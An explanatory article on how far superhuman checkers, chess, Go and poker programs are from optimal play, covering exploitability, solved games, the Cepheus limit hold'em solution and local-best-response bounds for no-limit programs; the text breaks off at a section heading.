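# How far superhuman game-playing programs are from optimal play

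## What optimal play means and which distances can be measured

In game theory, a strategy for a two-player game is optimal if no other strategy can guarantee a better result against every possible opponent. Computer programs have overtaken the best human players at checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker. A program counts as superhuman when it reliably beats the best humans under stated conditions, but this doesn't show how far it is from optimal play, which depends on the game's rules rather than on human skill. Researchers can calculate that distance in some games, put a limit on it in others, and only estimate it roughly in the rest.

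The checkers program Chinook was much stronger than every human player by 1996, according to *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007), but being stronger than humans did not prove that it never made a losing move. Its developers proved that perfect play leads to a draw only in 2007, at the end of a computation they had begun in 1989.

### Strategies, best responses and the value of a game

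All of these games are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side wins, the other loses. Chess scores of 1, ½ and 0 add up to one, but subtracting ½ from each player's score makes the total zero without changing how the game should be played. In chess, Go and checkers, both players see everything, so these are games of perfect information, while in poker each player holds private cards. The guarantees described below do not hold with three or more players, as Schmid explains in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), so the poker results here concern the two-player, or "heads-up", game.

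A strategy assigns a probability to each legal action in every situation a player could face. In poker, a situation includes only what the player can see, so a strategy must assign the same probabilities in two deals that differ only in the opponent's cards. A deterministic strategy puts all its probability on one action in each situation.

If a player knows the opponent's fixed strategy in full, including its probabilities, finding the strategy that scores most against it is an ordinary one-person maximisation problem. The solution is called a best response. The calculation works backwards from the end of the game, taking the highest-valued action at the player's own turns and averaging over the known probabilities at the opponent's turns and whenever a card is dealt at random. One highest-valued action is enough at each of the player's turns, so there is always a deterministic best response.

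Now let the first player choose a strategy in the knowledge that a best response will follow. The sensible choice is the strategy whose worst result is least bad. Let the second player reason the same way from the other side. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two calculations meet at one number:

max over σ₁ of (min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)) = min over σ₂ of (max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)) = v₁

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two players' strategies, u₁ is the first player's average score, and v₁ is the game value, the first player's average score when both sides play optimally. An optimal strategy earns at least the game value on average against every opponent. A pair of optimal strategies is also a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In two-player zero-sum games, every Nash equilibrium is also a pair of optimal strategies, so the literature uses the two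 ideas interchangeably.

A game has either one optimal strategy or infinitely many, because any proper mixture of two optimal strategies is also optimal. All optimal strategies guarantee the same minimum expected result, but some can win more than others against opponents who make mistakes, so a chess program can be compared with several kinds of optimal player.

Exploitability turns these definitions into a distance. It is how much less than the game value a strategy earns against its best response:

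exploitability of σ₁ = v₁ − u₁(σ₁, best response to σ₁)

Zero means optimal. The formula seems to require the game value, which nobody knows for most large games. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, avoid the problem by letting the players alternate seats, as poker players do anyway. The values of the two seats cancel (v₁ + v₂ = 0), so only the winnings of the best responses remain:

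exploitability = ½ × (what a best response wins in seat 1 + what a best response wins in seat 2)

In two-player poker, the forced bets are a big blind in one seat and a small blind, half as large, in the other. A player who always folds loses one of these every hand, or 0.75 of a big blind on average. Researchers write this as 750 mb/g, meaning thousandths of a big blind per game, where a game is one hand. Poker players more often count big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100), and 1 bb/100 equals 10 mb/g. Johanson and colleagues cite a rule of thumb among professionals that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mb/g. Some papers report the sum over both seats, called NashConv, instead of the average, which doubles every figure.

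### Rock-paper-scissors with numbers

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 per game. Always playing rock breaks even, and always playing scissors loses 0.1, so the best response is always paper. The game value is zero by symmetry, so the player's exploitability is 0.1.

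Against a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, always playing paper earns r − s, always playing rock earns s − p, and always playing scissors earns p − r. These three numbers add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all three are zero, which happens only when r, p and s are each one third. Any other mix therefore loses to at least one of these replies, so the even mix is the only optimal strategy.

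The 40/30/30 player and a player who always plays rock tie on average, so they would look equal even after a million games. But the player who always plays rock is ten times as exploitable, because it loses 1 per game to its best response and the 40/30/30 player loses only 0.1 to its own. The match shows only that neither player's exploitability is below zero, which is true of every player.

Adding more opponents does not necessarily help. Always rock wins 1 per game against always scissors, while the 40/30/30 player wins only 0.1, so a tournament with enough scissors players would rank always rock higher even though it is more exploitable. The optimal mix would do worse than both because it averages a tie against every opponent.

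The same thing happens in games too complex to analyse by hand. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) used Leduc poker, a toy version of poker with a six-card deck, to match a near-optimal strategy against a program that had learned by a general-purpose trial-and-error method. The near-optimal strategy won 0.72 per game, which looks like a clear but moderate advantage. A best response to the program would have won about 2.4 per game, slightly more than a best response to a player who picks every action at random. So the trained program was no better than random in the worst case, which the head-to-head score did not show.

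### Three grades of "solved"

Solving a game means proving its value, and a solution can be ultra-weak, weak or strong. An ultra-weak solution proves the value but need not provide a strategy that achieves it. Hex is the standard example, because the first player is known to win but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards. A weak solution adds an explicit strategy that secures the value from the starting position, like the one Schaeffer and colleagues produced for checkers. A strong solution covers every position that can arise in the game, and researchers have produced one for Awari, a mancala game. A computer could in principle solve any finite game by working through all of it, so the definitions of weak and strong solutions are usually taken to require that real machines can run the strategy in reasonable time.

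A weak solution is optimal play in the full sense, but the definition of optimal play does not require winning from an opponent's mistakes. The checkers proof contains what a player needs to hold the draw. If the other side blunders, the proof does not necessarily contain the winning reply, because the draw can be proved without it. Two later papers propose extra grades with this in mind. *Othello is Solved* (2023), which claims a weak solution of Othello and describes it as only just above the criteria, suggests "semi-strong" for software that consistently makes the best move. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) uses "ultra-strong" for a strategy that improves the chance of beating the game value against a fallible opponent.

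Nobody has solved chess or full-size Go in any of these senses. Chess, like checkers, does have a strong solution of its last phase, called an endgame tablebase. This is a database with the exact result of every position that has few enough pieces. Its builders start from positions where the game is over and work backwards, one piece count at a time. The checkers database covers all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer.

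### How the programs choose their moves

The leading Go programs, and several of the best chess programs, combine a neural network with a tree search. DeepMind's AlphaZero set the pattern, and the open-source programs KataGo (for Go) and Leela Chess Zero follow it. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The search then grows a tree of continuations. Each pass starts at the current position and follows moves that have scored well so far, or that the network favours and the search has neglected, until it arrives at a position outside the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the estimate goes back up the path to update the averages there. One such pass is roughly what players mean by a "visit". When the visits run out, the program normally plays the move with the most of them. Training uses the same machinery: the program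 plays against itself, and after each batch of games an optimiser adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's visit counts and its estimates come closer to the actual results. At no point does anything in this loop compare a move with perfect play. (Stockfish, another leading chess program, searches by the older alpha-beta method, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move.)

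Poker programs are mostly based on regret minimisation. Here too the program plays itself, but for each action in each situation it keeps a running total of how much more it would have earned by taking that action than by following its current strategy. This total is called the regret, and in the simplest version the program picks its next actions in proportion to the positive regrets. A rock-paper-scissors player who has just lost with rock against paper has a regret of 1 for paper (a tie instead of a loss) and 2 for scissors (a win instead of a loss), and so in the next round plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. The strategy keeps changing from round to round, but its average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the usual algorithm in poker, extends this method to games with many decisions in a row. Heads-up limit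 hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes, has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. Because of this size, competitors for years solved an abstraction, a smaller game made by grouping similar hands (and, in no-limit poker, bet sizes), and used its solution in the real game. A strategy that is optimal in the abstraction can still have many weaknesses in real poker. Later programs such as DeepStack also search during play.

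### Why worst-case loss is graded in poker and nearly all-or-nothing in chess and Go

Exploitability separates poker programs quite finely, but it hardly separates chess or Go programs at all. Johanson and colleagues computed exact exploitability for seven entrants in a 2010 poker competition and found values from 135 to 422 mb/g.

The difference comes from what the opponent can control. In poker, an error costs money in proportion to how often the situation arises and how much is in the pot. A mistake worth five big blinds in a situation that arises once in a thousand hands adds 5 mb/g to the program's losses. The best response exploits the mistake whenever it can, but it cannot control the cards that lead to it.

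In a game without hidden information or dice, an opponent can repeat any sequence of moves that beats a deterministic program, one that always chooses the same move in the same position. Go with a fractional komi (the points added to White's score to offset Black's first move) has no draws, so one colour has a theoretically won game from the start. If any sequence of opposing moves beats the program when it has that colour, a best response is to play that sequence. The program's worst-case score is then 0 out of a possible 1, so its exploitability is 1. If no sequence beats it, its exploitability is 0. With the other colour, its exploitability is always 0, because the game value is already a loss and the program can't score below it.

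Draws add one step to this scale. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe but nobody has proved, then a deterministic program that can never be beaten has an exploitability of zero, and one that can be beaten as White or Black has an exploitability of half a point when playing that color. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, though few people would call the two equally good at chess.

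Hyatt (1999) reports that his chess program, Crafty, played over 20,000 games a year on internet chess servers, and that its human opponents liked to find a weak line in its opening book, the stored list of first moves, and play that opening repeatedly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarial policy, a player whose only purpose is to beat one fixed program. It won more than 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo at superhuman settings by luring KataGo into serious blunders, without playing Go well itself.

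Randomising makes the scale continuous again. Suppose a program with a won game plays perfectly except in one position, where it chooses a losing move 10% of the time. An opponent playing the best response knows the probabilities but cannot predict each random choice, so it steers to that position and wins 10% of games. Small chances of error accumulate over a long game. If the opponent can create fifty separate occasions for a 2% error, and each error loses the game, the program will lose about 64% of the time. Real programs vary somewhat, since opening books often contain random choices and parallel search can give different answers for the same position. Optimal play does not require randomness in games like chess, where a deterministic optimal strategy always exists, but it does in rock-paper-scissors, where every deterministic strategy loses 1 point per game in the worst case.

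Timbers and colleagues propose a different way to get a graded measure of how hard a program is to exploit. They train an attacker against the program and record how much training the attacker needs. Against a Go program they had built on AlphaZero's design, the attacker always succeeded eventually, but it took significantly longer when the program searched more. (The exploit relied on a computer scoring rule that counts dead stones as living ones, so human players would have awarded those games to the program.) In chess, the attacker beat an early version of the program but made no progress against versions with at least twice the training. They suspect that it never won a game from which to start learning. Such a failure is weak evidence that no winning line exists.

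### The available measures

A measurement of distance from optimal play can be exact, a bound or an estimate. It can also describe either the worst case, in which the opponent knows the program completely, or typical play, meaning the games the program actually plays. The rating gap in the table uses Elo ratings, which are fitted to game results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score. The Elo scale has no absolute zero and no built-in maximum.

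| Measure | What it reports | Exact, bound or estimate | Worst case or typical play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact exploitability | Loss to the best response, relative to the game value | Exact | Worst case |
| Lower bound on exploitability | Winnings of one particular opponent built to beat the program | Lower bound, with sampling error if it comes from a match | Worst case |
| Share of wrong moves | How often a move turns a won position into a draw or loss, or a drawn one into a loss | Exact where a solution or tablebase covers the position; otherwise an estimate, with a stronger program as referee | Typical play |
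| Value lost per move | Average drop in expected score, or in points on the board | Estimate, unless a solution supplies the true values | Typical play |
| Rating gap | Elo points between the program and a presumed perfect player | Estimate | Typical play |
| Handicap | Head start (stones or points) at which the program would score evenly against a perfect player | Estimate | Typical play |

Calculating exploitability exactly requires finding a best response to the whole strategy, which is possible only in games of moderate size. Heads-up limit hold'em, with roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, is barely feasible. No-limit hold'em has around 10¹⁶⁰ and Go around 10¹⁷⁰, far too many for a direct calculation. Even an exact figure measures losses against an opponent who plays the best response, and the program may never face one. Johanson and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone without the complete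 strategy could win the full 135 mb/g from the least exploitable program they tested.

A lower bound gives only a program's minimum distance from optimal play, so it can never show that the program is close to optimal. How much of the distance it misses depends on the attacker. Timbers and colleagues tested two attackers on simple poker strategies whose true exploitability they could calculate. They used their own trained attacker and local best response, a short-sighted opponent that needs little computation and that poker researchers use for this purpose. Against a player who acts at random, local best response found 65% of the true exploitability and the trained attacker found 99%. Against a player who always calls, local best response found 99% and the trained attacker found 69%.

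Counting wrong moves works well in chess, Go and checkers because every position has a definite value, whatever happened earlier in the game. Counting is harder in poker, because whether a bluff is an error depends on how often the player bluffs with other hands. The error is in the frequencies and may not be visible in any single hand. In all these games, the typical-play measures also depend on which positions come up. A chess program that errs once in ten thousand moves will score very well on all of them. But if an opponent can force that error from the starting position, and the error loses, the program's exploitability is still the worst possible.

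## Computing exploitability exactly in limit hold'em

Heads-up limit hold'em is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. Nobody could compute the exploitability of a serious program for it until 2011, when Johanson and colleagues made the calculation fast enough. Four years later, researchers used the same method to show that a program called Cepheus loses less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand in the worst case. The steps of the calculation are easiest to follow in a game with three cards.

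### A best response in one-card poker

Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a three-card deck of jack, queen and king. The first player either bets one more chip or checks (bets nothing). After a check, the higher card wins the pot. After a bet, the second player can fold and lose one chip, or call, in which case the player with the lower card loses two chips.

Suppose the first player always bets with a king, always checks with a queen, and bluffs with a jack half the time. Researchers call the resulting betting probabilities (1, 0 and 1/2) "reach probabilities", because they give the chance that the first player's own choices lead to a bet with each card. Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6.

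Now suppose the second player holds the queen and faces a bet. The first player must have the king or the jack, so the two options are worth:

call: 1/6 × (1 × (−2) + 1/2 × 2) = −1/6

fold: 1/6 × (1 × (−1) + 1/2 × (−1)) = −1/4

Calling loses less, so the best response is to call. The second player would prefer to call against the jack and fold against the king, but can't tell which card the opponent holds and so has to make the same choice against both.

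By the same comparison, the second player should call with the king and fold with the jack. Across all hands, including those in which the first player checks, the second player averages −1/3 with the jack, −1/12 with the queen and +5/12 with the king (each already multiplied by the chance of that card). These sum to zero, so the best response breaks even. By bluffing with one jack in three, the first player could have guaranteed the game value, an average win of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Bluffing half the time therefore has an exploitability of 1/18 of a chip per hand in this seat.

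The calculation in hold'em has the same steps but more rounds. It is done twice, once with the best-responding player (the attacker) in each seat.

### Making the calculation fast enough

Visiting all 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states of limit hold'em once would take about ten years at three billion states per second. Later papers from Johanson's group count 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states, which would still take more than three years. Johanson and colleagues combined four improvements, none of which introduces an approximation.

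Johanson and colleagues estimate that their largest single speedup, a factor of about 110, came from changing the order of the calculation. In the three-card game, the first player's betting probabilities of 1, 0 and 1/2 don't depend on the second player's card, because the first player can't see it. A conventional calculation looks them up again for every card the second player might hold. Johanson and colleagues instead walk through a public tree, which contains only the bets and shared cards that both players can see. At each point they pass down a list of the opponent's reach probabilities, with one entry per possible hand, and pass back a list of values, with one entry for each hand the attacker might hold. The attacker still chooses separately for each hand. Since a hold'em player can hold any of 1,326 two-card hands, one look-up can replace up to 1,326. Look-ups are slow because strategies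 can take up many gigabytes on disk.

The program can also save time at final positions. Once all five shared cards are on the table, each player could hold any of 1,081 hands, and comparing every pair takes more than a million steps. But only the order of strength matters, so the program can sort the hands from weakest to strongest and go through the list once, keeping running totals of the probability that the opponent's hand is weaker, equal or stronger. Because the two players can't hold the same card, the program subtracts the opposing hands that contain either of the attacker's cards, then adds back the hand containing both, which it has subtracted twice. This gives the same answer 7.7 times faster.

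Suits have no ranking in poker, so deals that differ only in the names of the suits are equivalent. The program evaluates one deal from each group of equivalent deals and multiplies the result by the size of the group, which makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This is valid only if the strategy being tested also plays equivalent deals identically.

Finally, the game splits into independent parts after the first round of betting. There are 7 ways for the betting to reach the next round and 1,755 distinct flops (the first three shared cards), giving 12,285 parts for each seat. Each part takes about 4.5 minutes, for a total of 76 CPU-days across both seats. Working in parallel, 72 processors can finish them all in just over a day.

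### What the first measurements found

Johanson and colleagues began with players that need no skill. Always folding is exploitable for 750 mbb/g (the later abbreviation for the mb/g used above), always calling for 1,163, and always raising for 3,698. The figure for always raising matched a calculation posted on a poker forum in 2007, which gave an independent check on the method.

They then measured seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The last column gives each program's average result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program there.

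| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 135 | −3 ± 2 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 141 | −1 ± 4 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | – |
| GS6.IRO | 318 | −37 ± 6 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 |

All seven lose less in the worst case than a player who folds every hand, though Littlerock loses more than half as much as that player. The paper describes the first five programs as similar in tournament play. GS6.IRO's loss of 37 mbb/g doesn't fit that description well. The other four and PULPO finished within 10 mbb/g of one another against Rockhopper, but their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399 mbb/g. Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean.IRO, which it narrowly beat.

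PULPO, the second most exploitable of the seven programs, won the competition's bankroll event, where the goal is to win as much as possible from the whole field. It uses a deterministic strategy that trades a larger worst-case loss for larger wins against weak opponents. Programs with low exploitability can also win tournaments. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, reports that Slumbot won both the bankroll and the knockout-style event in 2012 and, at 91 mbb/g, was the least exploitable of the four programs he measured that year.

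### Larger abstractions and longer solving

Most of these programs played a strategy computed by solving an abstraction of the game. In experiments on a toy poker game, finer abstractions sometimes gave much more exploitable strategies, contrary to what researchers had assumed. Johanson and colleagues looked for the same effect in limit hold'em by testing four ways of grouping hands, each at several sizes. With every method, larger abstractions lowered exploitability, although the gains diminished.

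They also found that the exploitability of the University of Alberta's own programs fell steadily, from 298 mbb/g in 2007 to 135 in 2010, but their series has no entry for 2009. A later paper from the group, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), gives 441 for that year's program, the highest figure in its list. The 2009 program's developers had solved a very large abstraction in separate pieces, a method with no guarantee about how exploitable the combined strategy will be.

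When the solver ran for longer on one abstraction, exploitability in the abstract game kept falling, as the theory predicts. In the full game, exploitability dropped quickly at first and then rose slowly over billions of further iterations. Johanson and colleagues call this a form of overfitting, in which a machine learning system keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on other data. A likely reason is that the solver optimizes its strategy against an opponent who groups hands in the same way, whereas a best-responding opponent in the full game can tell those hands apart.

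An experiment in Johanson's thesis supports this explanation. Ordinary counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) on the group's 2011 abstraction produced a strategy exploitable for 104 mbb/g. CFR-BR, which searches for the strategy within an abstraction that is least exploitable in the full game, produced one exploitable for 37 mbb/g on the same abstraction. So nearly two thirds of the original exploitability came from choosing the wrong strategy within the abstraction, and the abstraction itself accounted for at most the remaining 37 mbb/g.

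Polaris, the Alberta program that narrowly beat human professionals in 2008, contained strategies that its developers had trained with altered payoffs to make them more aggressive. Adding 7% to the winner's payoff also lowered exploitability, from 235 to 227 mbb/g for strategies computed in the same abstraction. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the altered payoffs may hide some of the errors that abstraction introduces, but they did not establish the cause.

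In 2012 Johanson tried an abstraction that kept every meaningful distinction in the first three betting rounds and grouped hands only in the last. It needed about two terabytes of memory and reduced exploitability to 26.6 mbb/g. The group's target was 1 mbb/g, and he concluded that no abstraction small enough for them to handle at the time would reach it.

### Cepheus

The group reached its target by solving the full game. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) introduced Cepheus, which uses no abstraction apart from treating equivalent suits alike. That still leaves 1.38 × 10¹³ decision points, about a thousand times more than in any poker game solved before.

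Cepheus relies on CFR+, a variant of CFR that Oskari Tammelin devised. In ordinary CFR, an action whose total regret has fallen to −100 and then starts to gain 1 per iteration needs 100 iterations to get back to zero, and the program will not normally choose it before then. CFR+ removes this delay by never letting a total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + regret from this iteration)

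The action can then return to play in the next iteration. CFR+ also updates the entire game each time instead of a random sample, alternates updates between the two players, and gives later iterations more weight in the average strategy. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) published a proof in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* that this average approaches an equilibrium. The guaranteed rate is no better than ordinary CFR's, but CFR+ was much faster in their experiments.

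Storing the strategy and the regrets as ordinary numbers would have taken 262 terabytes. The team rounded the values to integers and sorted similar hands next to each other so that the data compressed to 10.9 terabytes. They divided the game into 110,565 parts and ran the computation on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. Each iteration took about an hour, and the whole run took 1,579 iterations, 68.5 days and 900 core-years.

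The convergence proof applies to the average strategy, but Cepheus plays the strategy from the final iteration, because the team measured both and found the final one less exploitable. The evidence that Cepheus is close to optimal is therefore the best-response calculation, which gave an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. That number doesn't depend on the proof, but a mistake in the best-response program could change it, so the team checked the program on small games and against independent results for simple hold'em strategies.

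The same calculation bounds the game's value to the dealer. When Cepheus is the dealer, even a best response loses 87.7 mbb/g to it, so the dealer can guarantee at least that much. When Cepheus is in the other seat, a best response wins 89.7 mbb/g as the dealer, so the dealer can't guarantee more than that. Half the gap between these bounds is Cepheus's exploitability, apart from rounding.

The strategy also bears on some old arguments among poker players. As dealer, Cepheus almost never opens by calling instead of raising or folding (0.06% of the time), which agrees with conventional advice. It also almost never makes the last permitted raise in the first round as dealer, even with a pair of aces, while some strong human players make that raise with many hands. But Cepheus approximates only one optimal strategy, and others may play these situations differently.

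### What "essentially solved" claims

Unlike the weak solution of checkers, Cepheus can fall short of the game value, by up to 0.986 mbb/g. Bowling and colleagues therefore call the game "essentially weakly solved". By this they mean that a human lifetime of play would not be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the strategy is imperfect. Their imagined opponent plays a best response without a single mistake, at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so:

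hands played = 200 × 12 × 365 × 70 ≈ 61.3 million

standard error of the average result = 5 / √61,300,000 big blinds ≈ 0.64 mbb/g

threshold = 1.64 × 0.64 ≈ 1.05 mbb/g

The factor 1.64 comes from the normal distribution, in which 5% of results fall more than 1.64 standard errors below the average. If a strategy is exploitable for 1.05 mbb/g, the perfect opponent has a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of play. "Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" rounds this threshold to 1 mbb/g, and Cepheus is exploitable for slightly less than that.

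This claim is weaker than it may sound. With an exploitability of 0.986, the perfect opponent would finish ahead in about 94% of lifetimes and win an average of around 60,000 big blinds per lifetime. A computer could play a billion hands, after which its expected winnings would be more than six standard errors above zero. The threshold depends on how many hands a person can play and how much luck each hand involves, so it marks the point where the remaining error stops mattering to human players. However, the argument assumes an opponent stronger than any human, since no human could memorise a best response covering trillions of decision points.

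The team also chose the 1 mbb/g target in advance, and set the precision of the stored numbers so that the run would reach it within the available disk space. The figure of 0.986 therefore doesn't show the limit of what CFR+ can achieve. The 2017 version of the paper repeats the figure.

### Where exact exploitability can mislead

The calculation requires a fixed strategy. Polaris contained five, with exploitabilities from 227 to 264 mbb/g. The 2017 paper lists Polaris 2008 at 235, the figure for only one of them. If a program switches strategies as it learns about its opponent, a best response must account for the switching rule and everything the program remembers from earlier hands. That is a much larger problem than a single hand of poker, and the exploitability of each strategy doesn't determine that of the whole program.

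The calculation also needs the program's action probabilities in every situation, including those that would almost never come up in a match. Records of past games don't provide them, and some programs take too long to compute them. For this reason, Bowling and colleagues give no exploitability for PsOpti4, a program from 2003. Johanson and colleagues could also measure only programs whose authors cooperated, so the seven entrants from 2010 may not represent the whole field.

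Even a correct figure measures losses to an opponent who knows the entire strategy in advance. Bowling and colleagues had Cepheus play long matches against the Alberta group's older programs, which shows how much a nearly perfect player wins without that knowledge. The 2010 program, exploitable for 135 mbb/g, lost only 11 mbb/g to Cepheus. The 2009 program, exploitable for 441, lost 19, less than Polaris 2008, which lost 22. Cepheus doesn't adjust to its opponents' mistakes, so a player who studied the 2009 program could win far more than 19 mbb/g from it. To be sure of winning 441, that player would need to know its whole strategy.

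## Finding lower bounds on exploitability in no-limit hold'em

No-limit hold'em uses the same cards and betting rounds as limit hold'em, but a player can bet any number of chips up to all they have left. In the version most researchers use, both players start each hand with 200 big blinds, or 20,000 chips, so a single situation can offer thousands of legal bets, compared with at most three actions in limit hold'em. The no-limit game therefore has about 10¹⁴⁶ times as many decision points, which makes the exact best-response calculation infeasible.

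Any opponent that beats a program provides a lower bound on the program's exploitability. If the opponent wins 500 mbb/g over enough hands in both seats, the program's exploitability is at least 500 mbb/g, even if that opponent is poor at poker in general. If the opponent loses, the program's exploitability could still be zero or several thousand mbb/g.

Until 2016, researchers compared no-limit programs only by their results against each other. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response (LBR), which looks only one action ahead.

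### How local best response chooses an action

LBR has full access to the program's strategy but can't see its cards. It plays ordinary hands and keeps a list of probabilities, called the range, with one entry for each of the 1,326 two-card hands. At the start of a hand, it gives equal probability to every hand that doesn't contain one of its own cards. Each time the program acts, LBR looks up how likely the program was to take that action with each possible hand, and updates the range by Bayes' rule:

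new probability of a hand = old probability × chance that the program takes this action with it, rescaled so that all entries add up to 1

Because LBR reads these chances directly from the strategy, the range is exact.

When it is LBR's turn, it compares folding, calling and a fixed set of bet sizes. It counts folding as 0. To value a call, it assumes that neither player will bet again, deals out every possible combination of the remaining shared cards, and works out its average chance w of winning against the range:

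value of calling = w × pot − (1 − w) × cost of calling

For a raise of a chips on top of the call, LBR first uses the program's strategy to find f, the chance that the program folds in reply. It then reduces the probability of each hand by the chance that the program folds it, and works out a new chance of winning, w′, against the hands that remain:

value of raising = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + a) − (1 − w′) × (cost of calling + a)]

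LBR takes the action with the highest value, and folds if no value is above zero.

### One decision with numbers

Suppose all five shared cards are on the table, the pot holds 10 big blinds, and the program has just checked. For simplicity, suppose also that its hand is strong, medium or weak, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% before the check. The program checks 25% of strong hands, 75% of medium hands and 50% of weak hands. Multiplying gives 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10, which rescale to probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% after the check.

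LBR's own hand beats the medium and weak hands and loses to the strong ones. Checking costs nothing and wins 80% of the time:

check: 0.8 × 10 = 8

If LBR bets 10, the strategy folds every weak hand and half of the medium ones, so f = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The remaining hands are strong and medium in the ratio 2 to 3, so w′ = 0.6:

bet 10: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10) = 9

If LBR bets 40, suppose only the strong hands call. Then f = 0.8 and w′ = 0:

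bet 40: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (0 − 40) = 0

LBR therefore bets 10. Its estimate of 9 doesn't account for the program raising, which could make the bet worth less. Errors like this make LBR a weaker opponent, but the lower bound is still valid because it is calculated from LBR's winnings in actual play, not its estimates.

Lisý and Bowling first tried LBR on a player who always calls, because the best response to that player is easy to work out. It waits until all the shared cards are out, then bets all 200 big blinds whenever it is more likely than not to be ahead. It bets in half of all hands and wins three quarters of those bets, for an average of 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won only 34 per hand because it went all-in as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%, and in some of those hands the later cards made it lose. It won 49 when the researchers made it check or call through the first two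 rounds, which shows that taking options away from a short-sighted attacker can make it stronger.

### What LBR won from the competition programs

Lisý and Bowling then tested four entrants in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, all of which played the solution to an abstraction of the game. Two were older University of Alberta programs called Hyperborean, and the others were Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in 2016. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/g over 100,000 hands per setting, with 95% margins of error between 47 and 152. The 56 bet sizes run from 5% of the pot to about 95 times the pot, plus all-in.

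| Program | LBR can only fold or call | Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

Every entry is a lower bound, so the largest number in each row is the tightest bound. With 97.5% confidence, all four programs lost at least 3,180 mbb/g in their worst setting, compared with 750 mbb/g for a player who folds every hand. Even an attacker that never bet won hundreds of mbb/g from each program.

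Always folding is still a bad way to play poker. The top three programs of 2016 finished within 24 mbb/g of one another in their matches, and a player who always folds would have lost far more than that to any of them. Lisý and Bowling did not test the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, but they expected it to be highly exploitable too, because its developers had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's disk limit.

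### Grouped cards and unfamiliar bets

An abstraction can cause errors in two ways. The program plays all the hands in a group identically, and it has to translate any bet size missing from the abstraction into one that is there.

Suppose an abstraction contains only pot-sized and all-in bets, and the opponent bets twice the pot. A program that makes the translation error of treating this as a pot-sized bet will call with too many hands. Calling a pot-sized bet risks one pot to win two, so it is profitable if the player wins more than a third of the time. Calling the actual bet risks two pots to win three, so the player needs to win more than 40% of the time.

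However, Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the losses to the grouping of cards. The two Hyperborean programs lost 4,743 and 4,789 mbb/g when LBR used only the bet sizes in their own abstractions, which require no translation. Their strategies were probably close to an equilibrium of the abstract game, as was usual for competition programs by then, so card grouping is the most likely cause of these losses. Allowing all 56 bet sizes raised the 2013 program's loss only to 5,062 and did not raise the 2014 program's at all. This comparison may understate the harm from translation, since LBR is greedy and doesn't always make good use of extra bet sizes.

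Translation did much more damage to a strategy called Full Cards. It groups no hands, but to fit in memory it considers only pot-sized and all-in bets, and it plays with stacks of 100 big blinds. LBR lost 536 mbb/g when it kept to those two bets, but won 2,403 when it could use all 56 sizes in the last two rounds. With only a handful of sizes outside the abstraction, it won 1,849. Against a softer translation, which picks at random between nearby bet sizes, LBR still won 1,981 ± 224. In 2016, then, developers could distinguish either the cards or the bets finely, and both choices left a program that lost thousands of mbb/g to LBR.

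Full Cards also provides a rare check on LBR. With betting restricted to the two sizes in the abstraction, the game was small enough to compute a full best response, which won 90 mbb/g against Full Cards, while LBR lost 536 mbb/g. A program can therefore beat LBR by a wide margin and still be exploitable.

### Act1 and Slumbot

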